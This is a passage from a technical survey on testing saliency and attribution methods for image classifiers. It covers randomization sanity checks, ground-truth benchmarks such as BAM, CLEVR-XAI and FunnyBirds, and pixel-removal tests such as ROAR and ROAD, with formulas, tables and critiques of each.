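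Smoothing strongly raised the SSIM of the gradient map and SmoothGrad, while it barely changed that of guided backpropagation. This confirms that noise had made the gradient-based methods look better in the test. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Around nine tenths of the gap remained, so the kind of noise that this averaging removes explains only a small part of it.

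The efficient test does not measure similarity at all. It randomizes the whole network at once and asks how much more complex the map becomes:

$$q_{\text{efficient}} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i$$

To compute the complexity $\xi$, the test sorts the map's values into $B$ bins, and $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. If the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 for the trained network, the complexity is 1.75 bits. If the random network's map spreads its values evenly over the four bins, its complexity is 2 bits, and the score is $0.25/1.75 = 0.14$. A positive score counts in the method's favor, because a map of a random network should contain less structure.

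Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. No method was best in every setting, and the rankings differed greatly from those of the original test. In the efficient test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient map and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. A control method that produces random maps ranked lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below it by small margins.

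These rankings may call for caution because the formula uses a histogram, which does not record where the values are in a map. If a map moved from the dog in a picture to the cat without changing its distribution of values, its score on the efficient test would be zero. The test may also favor guided backpropagation for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. In the analysis by Nie and colleagues, that method produces sparse lines for a trained network and the whole photograph for a random one, which could raise the complexity. A gradient map is noisy in both cases, so its complexity has less room to increase.

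Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the original test and its two revisions. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores after a slight disturbance of the images or the network, and different scores after a severe one. They rated each test from 0 to 1 in 16 combinations of networks, datasets and groups of methods. At least one revised test beat the original in every combination, but each did so in only 12. The average ratings were close, at 0.65 for the efficient test, 0.62 for the smooth one and 0.61 for the original.

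Another weakness of the smooth test, which its developers point out, is that it removes noise that the user sees, and so tests a different map from the one in use. The test also barely distinguishes the plain gradient from SmoothGrad, because it smooths both. Every method they tried passes by the simplest standard, which is whether the map changes at all.

### Reporting in 2026

Sarpong and Commey's survey ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The items to report include the result of at least one randomization test, the random seeds used, and whether the values are signed, absolute, normalized or clipped.

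The survey's own sample reports show how easily a report can omit important details. The one on a credit-risk model states that the attributions had a cosine similarity below 0.1 to those of a random model, but the one on integrated gradients for ResNet-50 states only that the method passed cascading randomization. It omits both the similarity measure and the treatment of signs, even though Sundararajan and Taly found that the treatment of signs could move the correlation for integrated gradients from nearly 1 to 0.

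Some studies that cite the test measure something else. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers by choosing one stop at a time. Afifi used gradients to find the most important stop, altered that stop's data and counted how often the network's next choice changed. In an attention-based network, the choice changed in 47% of cases with trained weights and 27% with random ones. In a network designed for graphs, the figures were 49% and 12%. Afifi concludes that part of the attention-based network's saliency comes from its architecture rather than training.

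That conclusion does not follow, because these figures compare the networks' decisions, not their maps. A random network also responds to some stops more than others. A perfect method would find those stops, and altering them could change the random network's choice just as often. Conversely, a ranking that ignored the weights and always put the nearest customer first might look good because nearby customers influence trained networks' choices.

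### Settings to fix and report

The disputes suggest how to run the weight test so that others can interpret the result:

1. **The output.** Explain the same class before and after randomization, as Sundararajan and Taly did. Otherwise the map may change only because the random network prefers another class.
2. **The layers.** Randomize the last layer alone to test whether the map depends on how the network turns features into class scores. Randomize the whole network to test whether the map depends on training at all. For anything in between, state the order.
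3. **The random weights.** State their distribution and whether the biases and normalization variables are random too. With one common distribution, Kokhlikyan and colleagues saw the infidelity of integrated gradients on Inception rise from 2.8 to more than 12 million, and they note that this depends on how the weights are drawn. Repeat the test with several seeds.
4. **The change in the model.** Compare the logits before and after. If they are still strongly correlated, a similar map may be correct.
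5. **The maps.** Report results with and without signs, state how the maps were scaled, and show them as users will see them. For a method that multiplies by the image, repeat the comparison without the multiplication.
6. **The images.** Include some with two or more objects, so that a map cannot look right just by outlining the only object in the picture.
7. **The reference levels.** Compute the same similarity score for the image multiplied by two sets of random numbers and for two maps of pure noise. A correlation of 0.4 means little until the reader knows that the image alone produces 0.42.

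## Testing explanations on data where the answer is known

The randomization tests can show that a map depends on the model, but not that it marks the right pixels. Checking the pixels requires knowing which features the network uses. Researchers can get close to this by training a network on data built so that only certain features predict the right answer, then checking whether the explanation highlights those features.

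A network may have more than one way to reach the right answer. If a picture of a cab also contains the word "cab", the network can use the car, the word or both. These experiments therefore need independent evidence of what the network learned, such as its accuracy when one of the features is missing.

### Photographs with written captions

Kim and colleagues used this kind of picture. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption in each one, and trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. At 0% noise, the caption always named the right class. At 30% noise, each photograph had a 30% chance of carrying a random word instead, such as "rabbit".

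They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. The more a network had learned to rely on the caption rather than the object, the lower its accuracy should be. For cabs, the networks relied more on the object than on the caption at every noise level. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, which suggests that the networks relied more on the captions when the captions were dependable.

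TCAV scores closely matched these results. For each class, the researchers built one concept vector from the photographs and another from images in which they shuffled every pixel outside the caption. The score for the object concept was high for cabs at every noise level and rose with the noise for cucumbers.

To see whether saliency maps conveyed the same information, Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged one network, trained at either 0% or 100% noise. In each of six tasks, they saw four photographs of one class, each with its integrated gradients or SmoothGrad map. They rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model on ten-point scales, and how confident they were on a five-point scale.

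The participants identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs at 0% noise, they thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied more on the object. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not, so a user could not have known which to believe.

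The comparison was uneven because the researchers read the TCAV scores as numbers but judged the saliency maps by how untrained viewers interpreted them. No participant saw a TCAV score. The accuracy test is also only approximate, because although high accuracy without captions shows that the network can classify images from the object alone, a network that also uses captions when they are present could score just as well. The correct answer is clearest at 100% noise, where the captions were random words and could not help the network classify the images. Even there, the participants saw no clear difference in importance between the cab and its caption.

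### Objects pasted into scenes

Google Brain's BAM benchmark, introduced in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), replaced the human ratings with numerical scores. Yang and Kim cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs in MSCOCO, a collection in which objects are outlined. They scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image and pasted it at a random position in a scene such as a bedroom or bamboo forest. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of each combination, for a total of 100,000 images.

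The researchers trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. They then removed either the scene or the object and measured accuracy, where guessing would give 10%:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on gray | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Yang and Kim claim only that the objects matter much more to the object network than to the scene network, and the table supports this. They do not claim to know exactly how important any pixel is.

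For finer distinctions, the researchers trained ten scene networks, the first on images with dogs in one class of scene, the second with dogs in two, and so on up to all ten. A dog identifies the scene if only bamboo forests contain dogs, but doesn't help if every scene contains one. To test how much each network relied on the dogs, the researchers removed them from the bamboo forest images. Accuracy on these images fell by 14 to 21 percentage points for the networks with dogs in up to six classes, and hardly changed for the others. The dog's importance therefore dropped suddenly between six and seven classes instead of declining gradually.

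### Three measures of false positives

All three BAM measures use the average value of a map in a region $c$, usually the place where the object is. If $e(f, x)$ is the map of image $x$ for network $f$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, this average is

$$g_c(f, x) = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c} e_i(f, x)$$

and $G_c(f)$ is the mean of $g_c$ over the correctly classified images.

The **model contrast score** compares two networks on the same images:

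$$\text{MCS} = G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2)$$

Here $f_1$ is the network for which the object matters more. If the pixels in the object's region average 0.40 for the object network and 0.15 for the scene network, the score is 0.25. A method that gave every pixel a value of zero would never highlight an unimportant feature, but its contrast score would be zero.

The **input dependence rate** uses only the scene network. That network does slightly better without the pasted objects, so an object should get less attribution than the piece of scene it covers. The rate is the share of images for which this is true:

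$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[g_c(f_s, x_{\text{with}}) < g_c(f_s, x_{\text{without}})\big]$$

The **input independence rate** works with any network. Starting from the pixels of a dog, an optimization program looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that leaves the logits $f(x)$ almost the same:

$$\min_\delta\; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\| - \eta\,\|\delta\| + R$$

The second term keeps the change large, and $R$ keeps it within the dog's outline and the valid range of pixel values. In one example, the list of logits had a length of 31.9 and moved by only 0.2, although the dog was plainly visible. Let $g$ be the region's average attribution before the change and $g'$ its average afterwards. The rate is the share of images in which the two differ by less than 10%:

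$$\text{IIR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|g' - g| < 0.1\,g\,\big]$$

TCAV had the highest model contrast score, closely followed by Grad-CAM and then SmoothGrad. TCAV and Grad-CAM also tracked the dog's importance best across the ten scene networks, while the guided backpropagation maps barely changed. The other two measures, input dependence and input independence, do not apply to TCAV because it gives one score for a whole class. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the fewest false positives on input dependence. On input independence, most of the other methods gave the functionless dog much more attribution in over 80% of images.

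The plain gradient did well on the second and third measures but poorly on contrast. Yang and Kim therefore advise users to choose a method based on the measure that matters for their task.

The result for the functionless dog may partly reflect how the researchers displayed the maps. The dog as a whole does not change the logits, but its parts might, if their effects cancel. If the score is $x_1 - x_2$ and both inputs are 1, adding 3 to each leaves the score at 0 but changes gradient times input from $(1, -1)$ to $(4, -4)$. These values are exactly what each input adds to the score, and they still sum to 0. But Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, so the region's average before scaling rises from 0.5 to 2 and the method fails the test. With integrated gradients, completeness keeps the signed total for the whole image the same whenever the output stays the same, but someone who looked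 only at the positive values would still be misled.

### Forcing a network to use a planted feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise two objections to BAM. One is that its accuracy checks use images unlike any in the training data, such as a dog on plain gray. A network may fail on these images because they are unfamiliar, rather than because it ignored the object during training.

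The other objection is that the absence of a feature can be evidence. If only bamboo forests contain dogs, the absence of a dog is evidence that the scene is something else. A map explaining the answer "bedroom" could then correctly highlight where a dog might have been.

In their own method, Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned labels to photographs of two similar bird species, so that nothing in the original pictures predicted the labels. They then altered the images of one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring the edges of the picture. Only this alteration can lift a network's accuracy above chance. A network that ignored it would have less than a 1 in $10^{43}$ chance of getting 95% of 200 test images right.

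Let $F$ be the set of all pixels that the alteration could affect, in images of either class. This set also covers the evidence from a missing watermark. The measure is the share of total attribution that falls inside it:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

where $s_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. Zhou and colleagues expected a correct method to score close to 1.

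They trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration, and 70% of the networks were more than 95% accurate. None of the five saliency methods consistently put close to 100% of its attribution in the altered regions. The best was a version of SHAP closely related to expected gradients. It put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average, where a random map would put 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the evidence. None of them reliably found the least visible alterations, which people most need help finding.

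Even a faithful map may score below 1. High accuracy shows that the alteration determines the answer, but other pixels can still influence the logit. If the watermark raises the logit by 10 and the color of the bird's wing lowers it by 1, the answer stays the same, but a faithful map should give the wing some attribution.

Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which the original picture kept some of its value. They preserved each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise, so a network that ignored the alteration could reach an accuracy of at most $r$. Shapley values, which average over the order in which features become available, then set a lower limit on the alteration's share of the credit. If the alteration comes first, it raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1. If the original picture comes first, it raises accuracy to at most $r$, and the alteration adds at least $1 - r$. The alteration's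 share of the total gain is therefore at least

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[0.5 + (1 - r)\big]}{0.5} = 1.5 - r$$

With $r = 0.8$, it should get at least 70% of the credit. Many of the maps gave it less.

### Small objects and the reversal for Grad-CAM

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, obtained a ranking nearly opposite to BAM's. Their network answers questions about computer-drawn scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects on a gray surface, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Each simple question concerns a single object, so the correct map should fall mostly on that object.

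They scored the maps in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of total attribution that falls on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where $K$ is the number of pixels in the object. The table gives averages for all correctly answered simple questions and for the subset about objects larger than 1,000 pixels (about 6% of the picture).

| Method | Mass, all | Rank, all | Mass, large | Rank, large |
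|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Gradient map | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method that scored highest on the benchmark. Integrated gradients did best with a gray baseline, and both of its accuracies fell to 0.27 with a black one. SmoothGrad's mass accuracy fell by at least 0.10 when it used the noise level its developers recommend and no more than 100 samples.

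Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests and guided backpropagation failed them, so Arras and colleagues see a contradiction. They suspect that the randomization tests, and the retraining test of Hooker and colleagues, are too far removed from the model people actually use.

Much of the conflict over Grad-CAM comes from object size. Its map is too coarse to outline small objects, but on large ones its rank accuracy rises from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the gradient map's. The pasted objects in BAM were larger still, and BAM compares averages between networks instead of measuring how closely a map fits an outline.

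The result for guided backpropagation is more surprising. If a picture contained five objects of equal size, a map that outlined them all equally would have a mass accuracy of at most 0.2. Guided backpropagation reached 0.58, so its maps must have depended on the question. The network's design may explain this. Its later layers process pairs of positions separately before adding up the results, whereas the fully connected layers of VGG-16 mix all positions together. This could let guided backpropagation preserve information about which positions mattered. Arras and colleagues suggest another possibility, that maps lose their dependence on later layers only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer one.

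The masks are imperfect because they leave out the objects' shadows, which the network could use to recognize shapes. The measures have nevertheless spread to other kinds of data, and *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) provides software that applies them to artificial time series.

### Measuring importance by removing parts

A mask shows where the evidence is but not how much each piece of it matters. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, measured this with computer-drawn birds. Each of their 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can redraw a bird without its beak and show the background behind it. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the network had seen such pictures before. The true importance of part $j$ is the fall in the logit when it disappears:

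$$I_j = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ without part } j)$$

The researchers added up each map's values within every part and compared the resulting ranking of the parts with the ranking by $I_j$. They tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. Among the methods that work with any network, integrated gradients did best on average over all the tests. Grad-CAM tended to miss parts, perhaps because they were small. All the methods were weak at ranking the parts, even when they found the important areas. The methods' relative performance also varied between networks.

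Removing one part at a time can miss important parts because, as Hesse and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that the network treats the parts independently. Suppose the beak and the tail are each enough to identify a species, so the score is the larger of two equal numbers, one for each part. Removing either part leaves the score unchanged, so both get an importance of zero, even though removing both would ruin the classification.

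Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended this approach to bird silhouettes, time series and tables. They tested nine methods and found significant limitations. They also criticized BAM for comparing models with each other instead of scoring an explanation directly.

Their rule for tables shows how a benchmark can build in its own definition of importance. They lower one feature by a hundredth of its range and record the change in the output, which is nearly the same as measuring the gradient. For the score $x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 0.1)$, this makes both features equally important. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would assign them importances of 1 and 0.1. Those values correctly describe how much each feature contributes to the difference from the baseline score, but the benchmark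 would count them as an error.

### Evidence in the data and evidence in the model

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's answer. The two can differ even when the model is very accurate, because models can fit the same data in different ways. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore argues that known answers from artificial data are trustworthy only when researchers also build the model by hand.

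The difference determines what counts as a false positive. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses pictures of a shape made of four squares in background noise, and treats only the shape's pixels as important. The pictures come from a benchmark designed around suppressor variables, features that carry no information about the label on their own but help a model remove noise from other features.

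For example, suppose pixel A contains a signal plus some noise, and pixel B contains only the same noise. The model $A - B$ recovers the signal exactly. Pixel B alone carries no information about the class, so an explanation meant to describe the data should not highlight it. But the model gives B as much weight as A, and a scratch on the lens at B would change the output, so a map meant for debugging the model should highlight B.

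### Whether the results carry over

A method's score on any of these benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well it explains real photographs, which contain many overlapping cues. Hesse and colleagues concede that their artificial birds do not fully represent natural images. They tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but the networks learned to ignore these additions and the results hardly changed. *AttributionLab* (2023) defends its own simple settings as a controlled environment for examining methods before people rely on them.

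Yang and Kim also admit that a method that succeeds on BAM may not succeed on real images. But they argue that BAM is an easier test, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder ones too.

This argument is good when the cause of the failure is also present in real photographs. A method that highlights a pasted dog because it multiplies the map by the image will highlight a real dog for the same reason. The argument is weaker when the difficulty is specific to the benchmark. Grad-CAM's poor score on tiny spheres doesn't mean that it will miss a zebra that fills half the picture. BAM and CLEVR-XAI gave opposite rankings, which shows that a dataset can be easier for one method and harder for another.

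Zhou and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which developers run the test on their own problem. Before explaining the real model, a developer trains a similar one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and checks whether the explanation method finds it. For example, a hospital worried about timestamps on its x-rays could shuffle the diagnoses, add a small timestamp to the images in one class and train a network of the same design. The images, network design and explanation software would then match the real case. The planted feature should resemble the fault the developer fears, because the results varied with the kind and visibility of the alteration. If the method misses the planted timestamp, a map that highlights no timestamp doesn't show that the real model ignores them.

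### Using known answers to test other measures

Most users have only real photographs, for which the correct explanation is unknown, so they must rely on measures that don't require it. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used artificial data to test which of these measures are reliable. They placed small geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same mix of backgrounds for every class, and trained four networks to about 99% accuracy. They then scored the maps from ten explanation methods by similarity to the true outline of the shape, and checked which measures agreed with those scores.

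The widely used measure Average Drop agreed least, on both the shapes and the FunnyBirds images. It multiplies the image by the map and records how far the class probability falls, so it does not penalize a map for highlighting too much. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a meaningless map with a value of 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real explanations.

Domeniconi and colleagues count any attribution to the background as an error. This may be slightly too strict, because some of their shapes are filled and others empty, and the background inside an empty circle helps distinguish it from a filled one.

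## Removing pixels and retraining

Average Drop is related to the deletion test, which several of the studies above used to compare maps. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels step by step with gray, black or random colors. If the map is faithful, the class score should fall quickly. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) also uses the reverse order, replacing the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible.

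A common summary is the average fall in the class probability $f$ over $L$ steps, where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after step $k$:

$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

If the probability starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is $(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.475$. The map affects this score only through the order in which it ranks the pixels. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) point out in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* that two maps can look very different and still get the same score.

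Deletion tests remain popular, and *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) describes pixel removal as the standard protocol. But, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned, the score may fall merely because the network has never seen images with gray holes. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached 63.5%, so most of the information was still there, but the first network couldn't use it.

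This makes it hard to tell a good saliency map from a random one. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) reports deletion scores on ImageNet of 0.08 for SmoothGrad, 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.13 for a random mask, where lower is better.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
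2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean value of each color channel.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Compare the loss of accuracy with the loss after removing random pixels.

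The new network learns during training that the fill color carries no information. A larger loss of accuracy therefore counts in the map's favor.

The researchers used ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of bird species). They trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, with VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared applied to the gradient map.

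| Ranking used for removal | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient map | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |

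The three basic methods did worse than random removal. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but in their figures guided backpropagation slightly beat random removal on all three datasets when only 10% of the pixels were removed.

Plain SmoothGrad did even worse than the gradient map it averages. When the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed from Birdsnap photographs, new networks still reached 65.0% accuracy, less than two points below their accuracy on intact photographs. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random removal by a wide margin. Squaring a single map without averaging made the basic methods only slightly better than random removal.

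### What retraining changes

Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label:

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0$$

Here $z$ is the signal, $\eta$ is noise shared by all the features, and $\epsilon$ is a little extra noise. The list $a$ is zero for all but the first four features. The researchers removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly, so this ranking would have passed a deletion test. When they retrained the model, its accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

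They count this as a success for ROAR, but the deletion test was partly right, because removing the 12 features does harm the original model. Those features contain the same noise as the other four, so the original model can use them to cancel it, as the model $A - B$ did with pixel B. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four remaining features. ROAR thus measures which features a new model needs to learn the task, and the original model may have used others. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns a model's accuracy rather than any specific prediction.

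Redundant features, like the beak and tail in the FunnyBirds example, cause a related problem because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and test several levels of pixel removal, expecting accuracy to drop suddenly when the last redundant feature is gone.

But redundancy can also lead ROAR to give a faithful map a poor score. A faithful map of the horse classifier would reveal its fault by ranking the watermark first. With the watermark gone, a new network could learn to recognize the horses themselves. Its accuracy would then hardly change, so ROAR would score the map poorly.

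Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network differs from the one the maps explain. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. This argument is a reasonable defense of good scores, but it doesn't help interpret bad ones.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, object that ROAR also judges different explanation methods on different networks. They instead fine-tune a single network on a set of images, half of which are missing one of their 16 patches, chosen at random. They then delete each patch in turn and correlate the drop in the logit with the patch's total attribution. Fine-tuning changed ResNet-50's accuracy only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. Among the methods that work with any network, a version of integrated gradients did best, with a rank correlation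 of only 0.25. Yang and Kim's BAM benchmark requires no change to the network being explained, but it works only on specially built data.

### Why random removal did so well

One reason is how ROAR treats negative values. It removes the pixels with the highest values first, so the pixels that count most strongly against a class stay until the end. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that these pixels can be highly informative because classes share features.

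The researchers repeated ROAR on MNIST, removing 90% of the pixels. New networks reached 78.6% accuracy when the pixels were removed at random and 97.0% when the removed pixels were those integrated gradients ranked highest. When the researchers kept only the top 10%, accuracy was 99.0%. Integrated gradients had ranked some useful pixels near the top but left others in the bottom 10%.

The original study contains similar figures. On Birdsnap, networks trained on the top tenth of pixels according to integrated gradients reached 62.6% accuracy, and those trained on the bottom tenth reached 60.3%. A random tenth gave about 38%. Both ends of the ranking were informative, which helps explain why squaring improved the scores.

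Cai and colleagues recommend keeping pixels rather than removing them, partly because this ranks integrated gradients first, as they expected from theory. This is a weak argument because a test chosen for confirming a ranking cannot be independent evidence for it. In their own experiments on a Swin transformer, which lacks the usual convolutional design, integrated gradients did about as badly as a random baseline.

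The other reason is that the holes themselves can reveal the class. Suppose a network must tell whether an object is on the left or the right. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a gray patch where the object was, and a retrained network can use the patch's position to answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only masks that showed which pixels a method would remove. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for complete images.

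### ROAD

Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes less conspicuously. They estimate each removed pixel from its eight neighbors:

$$x_{\text{removed}} = \frac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of 4 direct neighbors}) + \frac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of 4 diagonal neighbors})$$

If the direct neighbors all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets $0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$. If neighboring pixels are missing too, a program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the pattern.

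Removing the most important pixels first gives one ranking of eight methods, and removing the least important first gives another. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill color and 0.61 with the new filling. SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients had been the worst of four related methods when the most important pixels were removed first, but with the new filling it was the best in both orders.

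Retraining also made little difference to the rankings once the holes were filled this way, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes. Some inconsistencies between the two orders remained. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) also notes that ROAD works only for images, because the filling relies on neighboring pixels being similar.

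The evidence on SmoothGrad is still mixed. In Hesse and colleagues' patch test, adding SmoothGrad lowered the score of every method they tried it with.

### The advantage of blurry maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, identify a bias that ROAD does not remove. Their argument starts from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a program alters a saliency map without consulting the model, the new map cannot contain more information about the model than the old one:

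$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

Here $A$ is the original map, $\tilde{A}$ the altered one, $X$ the image, and $Z$ the model together with the explanation method. $I$ measures how much a map reveals about $Z$ when the image is already known.

A map's ROAR score can still improve when the map reveals less about the model. Suppose an image has two independent pixels, each 0 or 1, and the label equals the first. Depending on the model, the map ranks either the first or the second pixel highest, and ROAR removes that pixel. When it removes the second, a retrained network is always right. If a program changes every map to rank the first pixel highest, the map no longer reveals anything about the model. But ROAR then always removes the pixel that determines the label, so the retrained network's accuracy is always 50%, and ROAR counts lower accuracy as a sign of a better map.

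Song and colleagues tested this on three image collections by either blurring the maps or spreading each local maximum to its neighbors. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Spreading the maxima improved ROAR in 74 and ROAD in 76. The exception was Grad-CAM, whose results were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse.

These improvements alone do not prove a bias, because blurring can average out noise and make the information already in a map more usable. A comparison that uses no explanation method is more convincing. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 71.0% after removing a random half of the pixels, but 28.2% after removing a random rectangle of the same area. With 90% removed, the figures were 62.0% and 5.3%. The rectangles were chosen without any information about the network, but they lowered accuracy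 more because a solid block hides whole parts of a bird, while scattered missing pixels have neighbors that show much the same thing.

Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of the removal masks, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and is low for blurry masks. Total variation accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods in each dataset and at each level of removal.

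This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread across the image. The two methods may well locate important objects, but doing better than the removal of scattered random pixels is weak evidence that they do.

### Disagreement between removal tests

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether removal tests agree with one another. They applied four saliency methods and an edge detector to a network trained on CIFAR-10. Gradient times input ranked best when they removed the most important pixels first and replaced them with the dataset's mean color. It ranked worst when they removed the least important pixels first, and the edge detector was then among the best. Using random colors instead of the mean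 also changed some of the rankings.

The edge detector does well because it gives low values to large areas of even color, and painting over those areas removes little of the information needed for classification.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each test ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable, and the highest they found was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. The method that ranks best on average may therefore not rank best on a particular image. They studied one network and one dataset, and they present the results as a warning rather than a general law. They left out ROAR because it takes a lot of computation and cannot score an individual map.

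### Using a removal score

ROAR scores a method across a whole dataset, using networks that nobody intends to deploy, so it gives little help to someone with a map of a single scan. It can still help in choosing a method. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible criteria because it controls for unfamiliar images, although the computation it requires has kept most applications small.

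For checking one map of one model, a deletion test with ROAD's filling is more direct. Scattered random pixels are a poor control because solid blocks have an advantage over them. A better control is the mask from another image's map, which has a similar shape but does not depend on the image being tested. If the image's own mask lowers the score much more than this control does, with several kinds of filling, that is good evidence that the model depends on those pixels. The test uses only the ranking of pixels, so it does not show that a pixel twice as bright in the map matters twice as much.

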